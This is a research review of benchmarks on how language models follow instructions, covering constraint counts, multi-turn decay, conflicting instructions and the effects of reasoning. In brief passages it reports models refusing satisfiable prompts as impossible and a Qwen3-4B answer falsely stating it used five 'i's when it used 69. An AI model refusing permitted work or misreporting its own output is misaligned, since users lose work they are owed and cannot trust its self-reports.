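Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems, re-ran the test in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). It first checked three of the original models and got similar curves. The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize built a vocabulary of 10,000. GPT-5.5 stayed at 99% up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well up to 5,000, but beyond that it often used its whole output limit on reasoning and wrote little or no report. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of the words at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro omitted nearly half at 2,000. Some failures were unrelated to keeping track of instructions.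 Claude's safety filter blocked some prompts because of chance combinations of alarming words, and GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote that the request was impractical.

GPT-5.5 could therefore handle thousands of instructions in this test, although it failed most of Vasileva's prompts with seven. The kind of instruction explains the difference. A required word can go almost anywhere and later text can't undo it, while a paragraph count has to hold until the last line. The models Vasileva tested met a paragraph count every time when it was the only constraint, but 40% of the time on average over all prompts. For required words, the figures were 98% and 80%.

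Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, found a similar dependence for GPT-4o mini, which had to replace certain words in a meaningless text with others. The model could follow about 37 replacement rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only about half as many when every word needed replacing. Saying that a model "can follow 200 instructions" means little without specifying the type of instruction and the success rate.

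### ComplexIF: several constraints in a conversation

*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) combines several constraints with a conversation of several turns, where a turn is a user's message and the model's reply. The model reads the conversation up to the user's last message and writes the next reply, which passes only if it meets every constraint stated at any point.

The benchmark has two parts, called splits. The *verifiable* split has 1,245 conversations of 4 to 10 user turns, each with one to three constraints from IFBench. The *rubric* split has 1,471 tasks with 1 to 20 criteria each, such as keeping the persona of a tour guide. Language models judge about 80% of these criteria, and programs check the rest.

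To build the verifiable split, Xu and colleagues took requests from older benchmarks and removed any constraints. One model planned the user's side of a conversation on the same topic, and another worked new constraints into the user's messages. A strong model, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, then played the assistant and wrote up to eight final replies. The researchers kept a task only if at least one reply met every constraint. They can make tasks harder by adding constraints or turns, and they set the two numbers separately, so they can measure the effect of each.

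| Share of tasks passed | One constraint | Three constraints | Whole verifiable split | Rubric split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3% | 31.6% | 48.4% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.3% | 22.8% | 36.2% | 70.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 15.3% | 31.5% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 38.6% | 13.5% | 28.8% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 12.1% | 27.5% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.5% | 10.2% | 26.2% | 71.5% |
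| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.9% | 10.7% | 25.6% | 69.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 32.5% | 11.2% | 23.5% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 30.2% | 11.2% | 22.2% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 27.2% | 9.8% | 20.1% | 61.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.5% | 7.0% | 18.2% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.0% | 8.4% | 15.8% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 19.7% | 7.0% | 14.8% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4% | 4.2% | 11.9% | 55.4% |

Many failures on the verifiable split are narrow. In one conversation, each sentence of a poem had to begin with the last word of the previous sentence. Claude Opus 4.6 failed because it ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light". The split uses IFBench's programs, which Yoon and colleagues showed can also make the opposite error and pass an answer that ignores the request.

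**Number of constraints.** On average, models passed 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two, and 12.5% with three. They met each individual constraint about as often however many there were, between 33% and 40% of the time, so the decline came from having to meet them all at once. Every model passed more tasks than it would have if its failures on different constraints were independent, by an average of 3 percentage points with two constraints and 6 with three. Xu and colleagues attribute this to some tasks making every constraint harder to meet, so that failures cluster in those tasks.

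The rubric split has the same pattern at a higher level. In tasks with seven to nine criteria, models met 92.5% of the criteria on average. If success on each criterion were independent of the others, models would have met all of them in about 54% of tasks, but they did so in 64.5%.

Turning thinking on raised Qwen3.5 9B from 16.0% to 28.0% on the verifiable split and Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6%. GPT-OSS 120B scored 12.7% at low reasoning effort, 16.5% at medium and 23.1% at high. By comparison, going from the 4B to the 27B version of Qwen3.5 added only about 7 points. With thinking on, the average Qwen3.5 answer grew from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100.

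This affects how to read the table, because the Claude and Gemini models had thinking on and nearly all the open-weight models had it off. With thinking on, Qwen3.5 27B would come second, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. The benefit also depended on the randomness setting. When Xu and colleagues turned randomness off, Qwen3.5 9B repeated itself endlessly in its reasoning on 73% of tasks and never reached an answer. With the developer's recommended settings, it ran out of space on only 2%.

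Asking for a plan in the prompt is a different intervention, and it had no consistent effect in Vasileva's test. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well when told to plan first as with a prompt of equal length that didn't mention planning. At least two of these models were already writing a lot of reasoning, so a plan may have had little to add.

Xu and colleagues had three models judge the same answers on the rubric split. As judge, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68.1% of tasks on average, GPT-OSS 120B 64.3% and GPT-5.5 61.2%. The ranking of the 14 models hardly changed, but verdicts on single criteria were less consistent. Pairs of judges agreed on 93 to 95% of these verdicts, but they would have agreed on about 85% by chance because about 90% of criteria pass under any judge.

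Claude Opus 4.6's lead on the rubric split deserves some caution because it also wrote the tasks, filtered them by whether it could solve them, and was one of the judges. It led by 5.2 points when it was the judge and by 1.6 when GPT-5.5 was.

### When a conversation gets longer

Xu and colleagues found no effect of conversation length between 4 and 10 turns. Models also met constraints from the first message as often as those stated just before the final reply. The design may have helped the models, because a strong model had written all the earlier replies and the model under test never had to recover from its own mistakes.

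In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming and word problems, into pieces. A simulated user revealed the pieces over several turns, and the model's replies stayed in the conversation. Across 15 models, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model got the whole instruction in one message. Giving all the pieces in a single message removed most of the loss, so the loss was not mainly caused by rewording the instructions.

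Models in that study often attempted a full answer before they had the information they needed, filled the gaps with assumptions, and kept building on those assumptions after the user supplied the facts. Their results also became much less consistent from one run to the next. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the drop may be different for newer models.

Models do seem to follow even simple instructions less reliably in much longer conversations. Kutomanov describes a 2026 benchmark, SEQUOR, in which models must follow constraints, taken from real chats, for 50 turns. Accuracy fell by more than 11% from the first turn to the last with a single constraint, and by more than 40% when the user introduced several one after another. A model judged compliance, so the exact figures are less certain than a program's count would be. Kutomanov reports that in Harada and colleagues'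 work, a judge model rated 66% of answers as meeting all ten instructions, while a program counted 21%.

### Forgotten, overruled or impossible

A model may break an instruction because it lost track of it, prioritized another instruction, or was given two that no answer could satisfy together. These failures receive the same score but need different remedies.

Repeating an instruction is a simple way to test whether a model has forgotten it. In MMMT-IF, a 2024 benchmark that Kutomanov describes, models answered questions about images over as many as 20 turns, while the user introduced up to six lasting rules about the form of the answers. The models followed 81% of the rules on the first turn and 64% on the twentieth. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised the share by 22 points on average. This didn't make the rules any easier, so the models had been breaking many rules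 they could follow.

Priority matters most when instructions come from different people. A developer usually puts standing instructions in a *system prompt*, which comes before the user's messages and is meant to take priority over them. IHEval, a benchmark by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), tests how models handle conflicts between the two. All the models did much worse on conflicting instructions than on compatible ones, and the best open-weight model resolved only 48% of the conflicts correctly. The models tested were from an older generation.

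A case from ComplexIF shows how hard it can be to tell why a model broke an instruction. The system prompt told Gemini 3.1 Pro to act as a social media strategist whose knowledge ended in early 2023, and to acknowledge this if asked about anything later. In the fifth turn, the user asked what was popular in June 2024, and the model confidently offered "the absolute latest playbook". It still kept the persona's tone and used an emoji, as the system prompt required, so it was still following part of the prompt. It may have forgotten the rule about its knowledge, or it may have put the user's request first. It could have followed both by admitting the limit and still giving general advice.

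Vasileva also wrote 444 prompts that were impossible to satisfy, such as one that banned the letter "e" and required the word "telephone". All 15 models resolved such conflicts the same way. When a banned letter conflicted with a required word, they included the word 73% of the time and never obeyed the ban. When one constraint banned digits and another required numbers with a given sum, they obeyed the ban 91% of the time and never produced the sum. The prompts did not specify which constraint should take priority, and a user could easily have wanted the opposite.

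The most useful response to such a prompt is to point out the contradiction. The company Deccan AI reports that, in its own test, GPT-5.2 at high effort did this and scored about 70% whether or not the instructions conflicted. Gemini 3 Pro scored 78.6% when instructions were in tension but compatible and 44.8% when they contradicted each other, because it more often tried to satisfy both without saying so. Models can also wrongly call a task impossible. In Vasileva's test, about half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on satisfiable prompts were refusals.

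Stating which instructions take priority may help weaker models. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite long lists of instructions, grouping related ones and noting which should take priority in a conflict. On lists of 8 to 20 instructions, rewriting raised the share of instructions followed by 11 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Sonnet did not improve. Reordering the instructions without rewriting them barely helped the two weaker models.

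## Following instructions with thinking switched on and off

Reasoning before the answer could help a model follow instructions by giving it room to list the constraints and try out drafts, but it could also hurt by putting hundreds or thousands of tokens between the instruction and the answer. Researchers have found both effects, often in the same model. The average effect differs between studies in size and even in direction.

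### Asking for reasoning in the prompt

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested models on IFEval and on ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions. In ComplexBench, a response that fails one constraint automatically fails any others that depend on it. Each model either answered directly or was prompted to think step by step about the constraints first. The scores below are the percentage of constraints met, with loose scoring on IFEval.

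| Model | IFEval, direct | IFEval, CoT prompt | ComplexBench, direct | ComplexBench, CoT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 67.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | 36.0 | 26.0 |

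Li and colleagues write that IFEval scores fell for 13 of 14 models, but their detailed results list only 13 models, 12 of which got worse. Those 13 models lost an average of 5.6 points. On ComplexBench, every model got worse. In a later version of the paper, presented at the NeurIPS conference, they cover more than 20 models and report the same overall pattern.

Turning on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own thinking mode made very little difference. Its IFEval score fell from 90.6% to 90.2%, or by about three of the benchmark's 834 constraints, and its ComplexBench score fell from 69.8% to 69.0%.

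Some of the reported loss may come from the scoring. In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to write a haiku in Italian without commas. With thinking on, the haiku had no commas, but Li and colleagues counted it as a failure because the reasoning contained commas. If their program often checked the reasoning along with the answer, their results overstate how much the answers got worse.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the scores of all six models they tested, by about 4 points on IFEval and 4 to 5 on ComplexBench. Both studies included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its IFEval score with an ordinary prompt was 90.6% in one and 79.5% in the other. This gap is much larger than the effect of reasoning in either study, so the setups must have differed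 in some other way. Claude may already have been thinking in Zhao and colleagues' study, which lists it as the thinking version.

Zhao and colleagues' figures are also inconsistent. IFEval uses a program to check whether a response meets each constraint in a prompt. The share of prompts with every constraint met can't exceed the average share of constraints met, but Zhao and colleagues report a higher share for every model and method, for example 80.3% against 78.9% for GPT-4o. Their results are therefore weak evidence that CoT prompts help, although Li and colleagues' results aren't clean evidence of harm either.

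### Where reasoning helps and where it hurts

Li and colleagues read all 541 IFEval cases and more than 1,000 from ComplexBench, looking for ones where reasoning changed the outcome. They describe two ways reasoning helped and two ways it hurt.

Reasoning helped with structure, such as writing valid JSON or putting the whole answer in quotation marks, and with unusual demands on wording, such as using the letter q six times. In one case, a cover letter had to end with a phone number and nothing after it. Without reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet put a full stop after the number, which broke the constraint. With reasoning, it noted that the number had to be the last text and left out the full stop.

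Reasoning hurt instruction-following when the model focused on content and missed a mechanical requirement, such as a word limit, or when it added something meant to be helpful, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language. One prompt asked for a hotel advertisement with no commas and told the model to repeat the request first. With thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeated one more sentence of the request than with thinking off, and that sentence contained a comma.

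Li and colleagues don't report how common each pattern was, so the examples show that the patterns occur but not how much each contributes to the overall loss.

### Attention to the constraint

Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws the model's attention away from the constraints. Attention here means the weights a language model computes before producing each token, which set how much each earlier token contributes to the next step. The model computes these weights in many layers, each with several parallel units called heads, and the weights within each head add up to 1.

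They measured *constraint attention* in five steps:

1. GPT-4o picks out the words in the prompt that state constraints. C is the set of tokens in those words.
2. The model answers the prompt twice, once directly and once after reasoning.
3. For each token t of the answer and each layer l, the researchers average the attention weights over all heads, and then over the tokens in C. This gives α(l, t) = (1/|C|) Σ a_j(l, t), where j runs over the tokens in C and a_j is the average weight on token j.
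4. They average α(l, t) over all the tokens of the answer, which gives one number per layer, β(l).
5. They subtract the β(l) of the answer with reasoning from that of the direct answer. A positive difference means that the constraints got less attention after reasoning.

The difference was positive in most cases. On average, it was larger when reasoning had worsened the answer than when reasoning had improved it, especially in the early and middle layers. The layer-by-layer results come from two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

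Part of this drop is nearly automatic, because attention weights must add up to 1. If a model spread its attention evenly over 200 tokens of text, each token would get 0.5%. Adding 200 tokens of reasoning would reduce that to 0.25%, halving the attention to the constraints even if the model handled them no differently. The measure also ignores attention to places where the reasoning repeats a constraint.

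This dilution doesn't easily explain why attention dropped more in the failures, because Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between the length of the reasoning and whether it helped (−0.18 to 0.15 across the two benchmarks). But the larger drop doesn't show that lost attention causes the failures. A model might attend less to a constraint because it has already started an answer that breaks it.

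Testing this causally would require changing the attention and checking whether the model then follows the constraint. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Venkateswaran and Contractor in which changing the attention weights during generation improved instruction following. That makes Li and colleagues' explanation more plausible, but it doesn't show that this is how reasoning harms instruction following.

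### The same weights in both modes

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) reports IFEval scores for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and Tencent's Hunyuan models with thinking on and off. The weights and task prompt were the same in both modes. The checking program received only the final answer, so commas in the reasoning could not break a rule against commas. The scores below are the share of prompts whose answers met every constraint under strict scoring.

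| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change in points | Fail to pass | Pass to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5% | 59.0% | −3.5 | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.0% | 70.6% | −2.4 | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.1% | 73.8% | −1.3 | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.5% | 76.0% | −0.6 | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.2% | 73.9% | −2.2 | 4.6% | 6.8% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 48.1% | 49.7% | +1.7 | 13.1% | 11.3% |
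| Hunyuan-4B | 61.4% | 64.7% | +3.3 | 12.6% | 9.1% |
| Hunyuan-7B | 63.4% | 63.4% | 0.0 | 11.8% | 11.6% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 71.0% | 72.5% | +1.5 | 10.4% | 8.5% |

Thinking lowered the score of every Qwen3 model and raised the score of every Hunyuan model except one, whose score stayed the same. None of these changes is statistically significant on its own. With Qwen3-14B, for example, about 26 prompts went from fail to pass and 29 from pass to fail.

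Switching thinking on or off changed the result on 10 to 20% of prompts for Qwen3 and 19 to 24% for Hunyuan, far more than the averages suggest. Some of these results would probably change after any small edit to the input, such as rewording a sentence. Senthil Kumar doesn't measure this, so it is unclear how many of the changes are specific to thinking.

Senthil Kumar also ran every test with randomness turned off. That may put thinking at a disadvantage, since the same setting often made Qwen3.5 9B repeat itself endlessly in the ComplexIF tests.

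### Planning and precision

Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 constraint types into three classes by how thinking affected Qwen3's performance on them. The *precision* class contains the nine types that thinking consistently made worse, such as avoiding commas, writing entirely in capitals and ending with an exact phrase. A single wrong character can break most of these. The *planning* class contains five types that thinking mostly helped and that involve counting or coordinating something across the whole answer, such as reaching a total number of words or limiting how often a letter appears. The *neutral* class contains the other 11 types, which showed no stable pattern.

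Across the Qwen3 models, thinking raised compliance with planning constraints by 5.3 percentage points, lowered compliance with precision constraints by 8.5, and raised compliance with neutral constraints by 0.6. These results can't confirm that the division is real, because Senthil Kumar used them to sort the constraints into groups. Sorting this way would produce differences between the groups even if the effects on individual constraints were due to chance.

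The Hunyuan results are a fairer test, because Senthil Kumar assigned the classes before looking at them.

| Change with thinking on, in points | 1.8B | 4B | 7B | A13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | +20.1 | +16.0 | +10.6 | +16.1 |
| Precision | −9.6 | −5.3 | −9.2 | −7.4 |
| Neutral | +4.1 | +1.6 | +1.6 | +3.3 |

All four models show the same split, which is good evidence that it isn't peculiar to Qwen3. The evidence is weaker than four independent confirmations, though, because one company made all four models and they answered the same prompts. The sizes of the split also aren't directly comparable with the Qwen3 figures above, because the Hunyuan averages give each constraint type equal weight, however rare it is.

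The class names are harder to defend than the split. Writing a set number of paragraphs or sentences seems to need as much planning as writing a set number of words, but the paragraph and sentence counts are in the neutral class. Li and colleagues also found cases where reasoning helped with quotation marks and exact endings, which Senthil Kumar puts in the precision class. These findings are compatible because reasoning can fix some answers of a given type while spoiling more of them. But they suggest that "precision" only roughly describes what thinking makes worse.

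### Longer answers and unused plans

Thinking can also change the length of the final answer, and a longer answer has more places where a forbidden comma could appear. For most of the Qwen3 models, the typical answer stayed about the same length, but some answers became much longer. Senthil Kumar therefore repeated the comparison using only pairs of answers with similar word counts.

| Pairs compared | Share of pairs kept | Planning | Precision |
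|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | +5.3 | −8.5 |
| Lengths within 30% | 58% | +4.5 | −1.6 |
| Lengths within 20% | 43% | +3.6 | −1.8 |
| Lengths within 10% | 24% | +4.7 | −2.3 |

When answers are matched on length, the precision loss falls to about 2 points, so length seems to account for most of it. However, the failure can itself make an answer shorter, as when a model forgets to repeat the prompt or gives one response instead of two. Matching on length then removes that failure from the comparison even though length didn't cause it, so length could account for less of the loss than it seems to.

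A model can also discuss a constraint in its reasoning and still break it in the answer. In one case, Qwen3-4B had to write a rubric for evaluating an employee, using the letter "i" fewer than six times. In its reasoning, the model went through possible headings word by word, miscounted several times and settled on a total of five. The answer ended with a note that it contained five "i"s, but it contained 69, because the model had filled in the rubric with ordinary sentences.

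Senthil Kumar tested this more broadly, using a small search-ranking model to score how relevant the reasoning was to each constraint. For planning constraints, the relevance score barely correlated with success (about 0.02). This suggests that the models often considered the right constraint but failed to carry the plan into the answer. However, the score is based on relevance to a topic, so it may not reflect whether the reasoning was any good.

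### Copying internal activity between the modes

Senthil Kumar also used *activation patching*, which copies part of a model's internal activity from one run into another to see whether the result changes. The experiment used constraints that a Qwen3 model had met in one mode and broken in the other. Senthil Kumar recorded the activity of one component in one layer while the model read the prompt in the successful mode, copied it into a run in the failing mode, and checked whether the new answer met the constraint.

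Of the 156 precision failures, 52% were fixed by at least one patch, compared with 31% of the 59 planning failures. Senthil Kumar takes this as a sign that a model more often has what it needs for precision once it has read the prompt, while planning depends more on the reasoning that follows.

This interpretation has a serious problem. Turning thinking off in Qwen3 only adds an empty reasoning block to the end of the input, and the patches covered only the part before that block. In this kind of model, the activity at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the copied activity should have been identical to what it replaced, apart from tiny rounding differences, and the patches should have done nothing.

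The changed answers may show only that very small disturbances can alter a borderline answer. The results fit that explanation, since it made little difference which component the patch replaced. Repeating the failing runs with no patch would show how often the answers change anyway, but Senthil Kumar reports no such control. Without one, the experiment is weak evidence about how planning and precision work.

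### Instructions about the reasoning itself

A user may also want the reasoning itself to follow instructions, for instance to be in a language the user can read. Kwon and colleagues tested this with 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense, each paired with one of six instructions about the reasoning: use a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a disclaimer, use JSON, write in capitals or avoid commas. For comparison, they applied the same instructions to reasoning that they had the models write out in the visible answer.

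The six open-weight models followed the instruction in 57.3% of visible answers but in only 15.6% of hidden reasoning texts. Qwen3-235B did best on both measures, with 78.7% and 25.0%. Compliance depended heavily on the type of instruction: DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the language requested, but no model ever wrote its reasoning in JSON or in capitals. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports a similar weakness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which complied only 5% of the time with instructions about its reasoning, such as not to use the word "chromosome" while working through a genetics problem.

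These results also show why it matters whether a program checks the reasoning, as in the haiku example. A model can obey a ban on commas in its answer and still use them while it thinks.

Compliance was lower on harder sets of questions, even when Kwon and colleagues controlled for reasoning length. Telling a model that its reasoning had broken the instruction and letting it try again raised compliance by an average of 16.6 points. Some of this gain occurred because the second round of reasoning was shorter and so fit the word limit.

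Training helped more, but it made the model less accurate. Kwon and colleagues rewrote reasoning texts to follow the instructions and trained GPT-OSS-20B on 238 of them. Compliance rose from 11% to 27%, while accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%. Further training raised compliance to 44% but lowered accuracy to 68%. The researchers suspect that the model had overfitted to the training questions, which came from a different source than the test questions. If so, better training data might avoid some of the loss in accuracy.

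### Constraints on mathematics problems

In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) argue that reasoning ability and obedience conflict more generally. Their benchmark, MathIF, has 420 prompts, each combining a mathematics problem, from primary school to competition level, with one to three checkable constraints. They tested 23 open-weight models, nearly all of them reasoning models. The best, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint on 50.7% of the prompts.

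Models usually solved fewer math problems when constraints were added. Qwen3-14B solved 71.4% of the problems without constraints and 64.3% with them, while a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning fell from 59.8% to 36.4%. Fu and colleagues also point out that few answers were both correct and compliant. When correct answers and compliant answers are each uncommon, that alone is weak evidence of a conflict between the two. Qwen3-0.6B solved 32% of the problems and met all the constraints on 28% of the prompts, so only about 9% of its answers would be both correct and compliant if the two were unrelated.

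Across the 23 models, those that solved more problems when given no constraints also tended to follow more constraints, with a correlation of about 0.77. If there is a conflict between reasoning and following instructions, it has to come from how a particular kind of training or a longer chain of thought affects an individual model.

Experiments by Fu and colleagues partly support this. Training Qwen2.5-7B on long chains of thought raised its average mathematics score from 13.6% to 23.1%, but the share of prompts on which it met every constraint fell from 16.0% to 7.9%. Much of that fall may depend on the training method. When they instead used reinforcement learning with a small extra reward for separating the reasoning from the answer, the mathematics score rose to 24.8% and compliance fell only to 14.5%.

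They also tested the effect of length directly. Whenever a small model was about to stop reasoning, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. The more often they did this, the fewer constraints the model met. This is better evidence than their finding that answers with longer reasoning broke more constraints, since hard problems both lengthen reasoning and make constraints harder to meet. Li and colleagues saw no effect of length, perhaps because their prompts led to much shorter reasoning.

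Finally, Fu and colleagues added "Wait" at the end of the reasoning and then repeated the constraints. The share of prompts on which Qwen3-32B met every constraint rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but the share of math problems it solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The gain suggests that the model had lost track of some constraints and could follow them when reminded. The drop in math performance could come from the interruption rather than from following the constraints. Adding "Wait" followed by irrelevant text would help separate these two explanations.

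### Reasoning only when it helps

If reasoning helps with some instructions and hurts with others, a model could try to use it only where it helps. Li and colleagues tested two methods of this kind, along with two that keep the reasoning and try to improve it:

- **Worked examples:** The prompt includes three or four corrected cases of reasoning and answers.
- **Self-reflection:** The model checks its reasoning and answer against the constraints and revises the answer if necessary.
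- **Self-selection:** The model reads the instruction and decides whether to reason.
- **Classifier:** A second model, trained separately for each model under test, makes that decision.

Averaging their results gives these scores:

| Method | IFEval, 13 models | ComplexBench, 10 models |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 63.8% | 58.9% |
| CoT prompt | 58.2% | 55.0% |
| CoT with worked examples | 49.3% | 54.7% |
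| CoT with self-reflection | 62.4% | 52.7% |
| Self-selection | 57.5% | 58.8% |
| Classifier | 63.1% | 58.9% |

Li and colleagues recommend the classifier as the most reliable of the four methods. It recovers nearly all of the performance lost with the CoT prompt, but on average it does no better than never reasoning. One reason may be that it mostly learned to predict that reasoning wouldn't help. Its training labels counted reasoning as useful only if it raised the score, so ties were labeled as not useful. The classifier also must be trained again for each model.

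Self-selection, in which models decide whether to reason, did poorly on IFEval because the models chose to reason too often. Three Llama models scored exactly the same as when they reasoned every time. Worked examples sharply lowered some models' scores, cutting Llama 3.1 70B's from 77.3% to 44.5% on IFEval.

Self-reflection was the only method that often beat direct answering on IFEval, doing so for 7 of the 13 models. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, rose from 63.6% to 74.3%. However, self-reflection requires a second round of generation, and it made most models worse on ComplexBench. The experiment didn't include self-reflection on direct answers, so the gain may come from the check rather than the reasoning before it.

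With recent models whose thinking users can't turn off, a remedy has to change the prompt, the effort setting or the answer instead.

### Adding a constraint that connects two others

Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. For instance, if a user asks for a detailed technical explanation in under 200 words, the system might add an instruction to use short sections with bullet points for the key details. They call this a *bridge constraint* because it offers a way to satisfy both of the user's original constraints.

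To decide where a bridge is needed, the system splits the prompt into separate constraints and generates 11 trial answers. It then estimates how much meeting constraint i reduces the chance of meeting constraint j:

w(i, j) = (average score on j − average score on j when the answer meets i) / average score on j

If the trial answers kept to the word limit 60% of the time overall but 30% of the time when they were detailed, w would be 0.5. The system looks for the set of links that connects all the constraints with the lowest total w. If a link in that set has a w above 0.3, the system treats the two constraints as conflicting and has a language model write a bridge to reconcile them. It also adds bridges between constraints that barely affect each other, so the model doesn't overlook either one.

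Zhao and colleagues report that this reduced broken constraints by 39% compared with an ordinary prompt. GPT-4o's score rose from 78.9% to 88.7% on IFEval and from 66.7% to 78.6% on ComplexBench. Without the bridges, it scored 84.5% and 73.2%, so the bridges account for about half of the gain. Although the paper is about large reasoning models, most of the six models it tests, including GPT-4o, are not reasoning models.

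The idea is sensible, but the inconsistent IFEval scores make the size of the improvement uncertain. The reported average of 24.5% more computation than an ordinary prompt is also doubtful. Generating 11 trial answers for every prompt should take many times as much computation as generating one, so the figure probably leaves them out. Eleven answers are also a small sample for estimating how constraints interact, since only three or four of them may meet a given constraint.

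## Finding a rule and applying it, measured separately

Scoring only the final answer doesn't show whether a model failed to find the rule or failed to apply it. Suppose one model finds the hidden rule in half of the tasks and always applies it correctly, while another always finds the rule but misapplies it half the time. Both score 50%. If a computer applied the rules the models found, the second model's score would rise to 100% and the first's would stay at 50%.

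A model can also reach the right answer with the wrong rule. If it mistakes "write the list backwards" for "sort from largest to smallest", it will still get 8, 12, 31 right, because that list already rises. The final score adds up both routes:

P(correct) = P(right rule) × P(correct | right rule) + P(wrong rule) × P(correct | wrong rule)

Researchers measure rule induction alone by asking a model for the rule and having a program apply it. They measure rule execution alone by giving the model the rule and asking only for the answer. Some studies measure both in the same models, as *The Curse of CoT* does on its own pattern tasks.

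### Rules that the examples determine

*InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that a known, finite set of examples determines completely, which avoids the problem of several rules fitting the same examples. Each rule rewrites a string by replacing or deleting some of its letters.

The rules come from three of the simplest known classes of string functions. In the class called *input strictly local*, the output for each letter depends only on that letter and the k − 1 letters before it in the input.

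For example, take k = 2, the letters a and b, and the rule "a becomes b when it comes right after b". The set of examples that determines a rule, its *characteristic sample*, consists of every string of up to k letters:

| Input | a | b | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | a | b | aa | ab | bb | bb |

The string b gives b, and ba gives bb, so an a after a b must become b. Comparing the other strings in the same way shows that nothing else changes. The rule therefore turns baab into bbab. The third letter stays the same because the letter before it in the input is a.

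A rule based on the previous letter of the *output* also fits all six examples, but it would give bbbb instead. The examples therefore determine the answer only for a solver who knows the class of the rule and the value of k. Hua and colleagues state both in the prompt, along with the alphabet.

The task grows quickly with k. With four letters and k = 4, the characteristic sample has 340 strings, and by the paper's count there are about 2.8 million ways to choose where three rules apply. The prompts in the main comparison contained 680 pairs, twice the size of the characteristic sample.

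A program compares the model's list of rules with the shortest correct list. *Recall* is the share of the true rules that the model found. *Compatibility* is stricter, since it requires the model's rules to reproduce every example in the prompt. These are the results for input strictly local functions with four letters and three rules, with ten functions behind each figure:

| Model | Compatibility, k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | Recall, k = 4 |
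|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 90% | 80% | 10% | 73% |
| o1-mini | 80% | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

At k = 4, o3-mini found most of the individual rules but reproduced all the examples for only one function in ten. The most common failure across models was to miss a rule entirely. When a model found where a rule applied, it usually got the replacement right.

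A single overall score can mislead because it depends on how the settings are weighted. On a larger set of 1,080 questions, o3-mini's compatibility was 5.7% when Hua and colleagues weighted each setting by the number of possible contexts, which makes k = 4 dominate, and 33.9% when they used the logarithm of that number.

Every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the study can't show whether reasoning helped. The two small OpenAI reasoning models did best, but they differ from the others in many ways. A closer comparison is between Llama 3.3 70B and a version of it that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning. With logarithmic weights, that training raised compatibility from 0.9% to 8.6%. With the original weights, both models stayed below 1%, and recall fell. Training on long reasoning seems to have helped in the easier settings but not in the hardest.

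Models did worse with more examples. Compatibility fell almost to zero when the prompt held four or five times as many examples as the characteristic sample, but it fell much less when the prompt repeated the same examples. Hua and colleagues conclude that new information hurt performance more than extra length did. In principle, the larger sample is no harder to satisfy, because any rule list with the right k that reproduces the characteristic sample is correct for every string.

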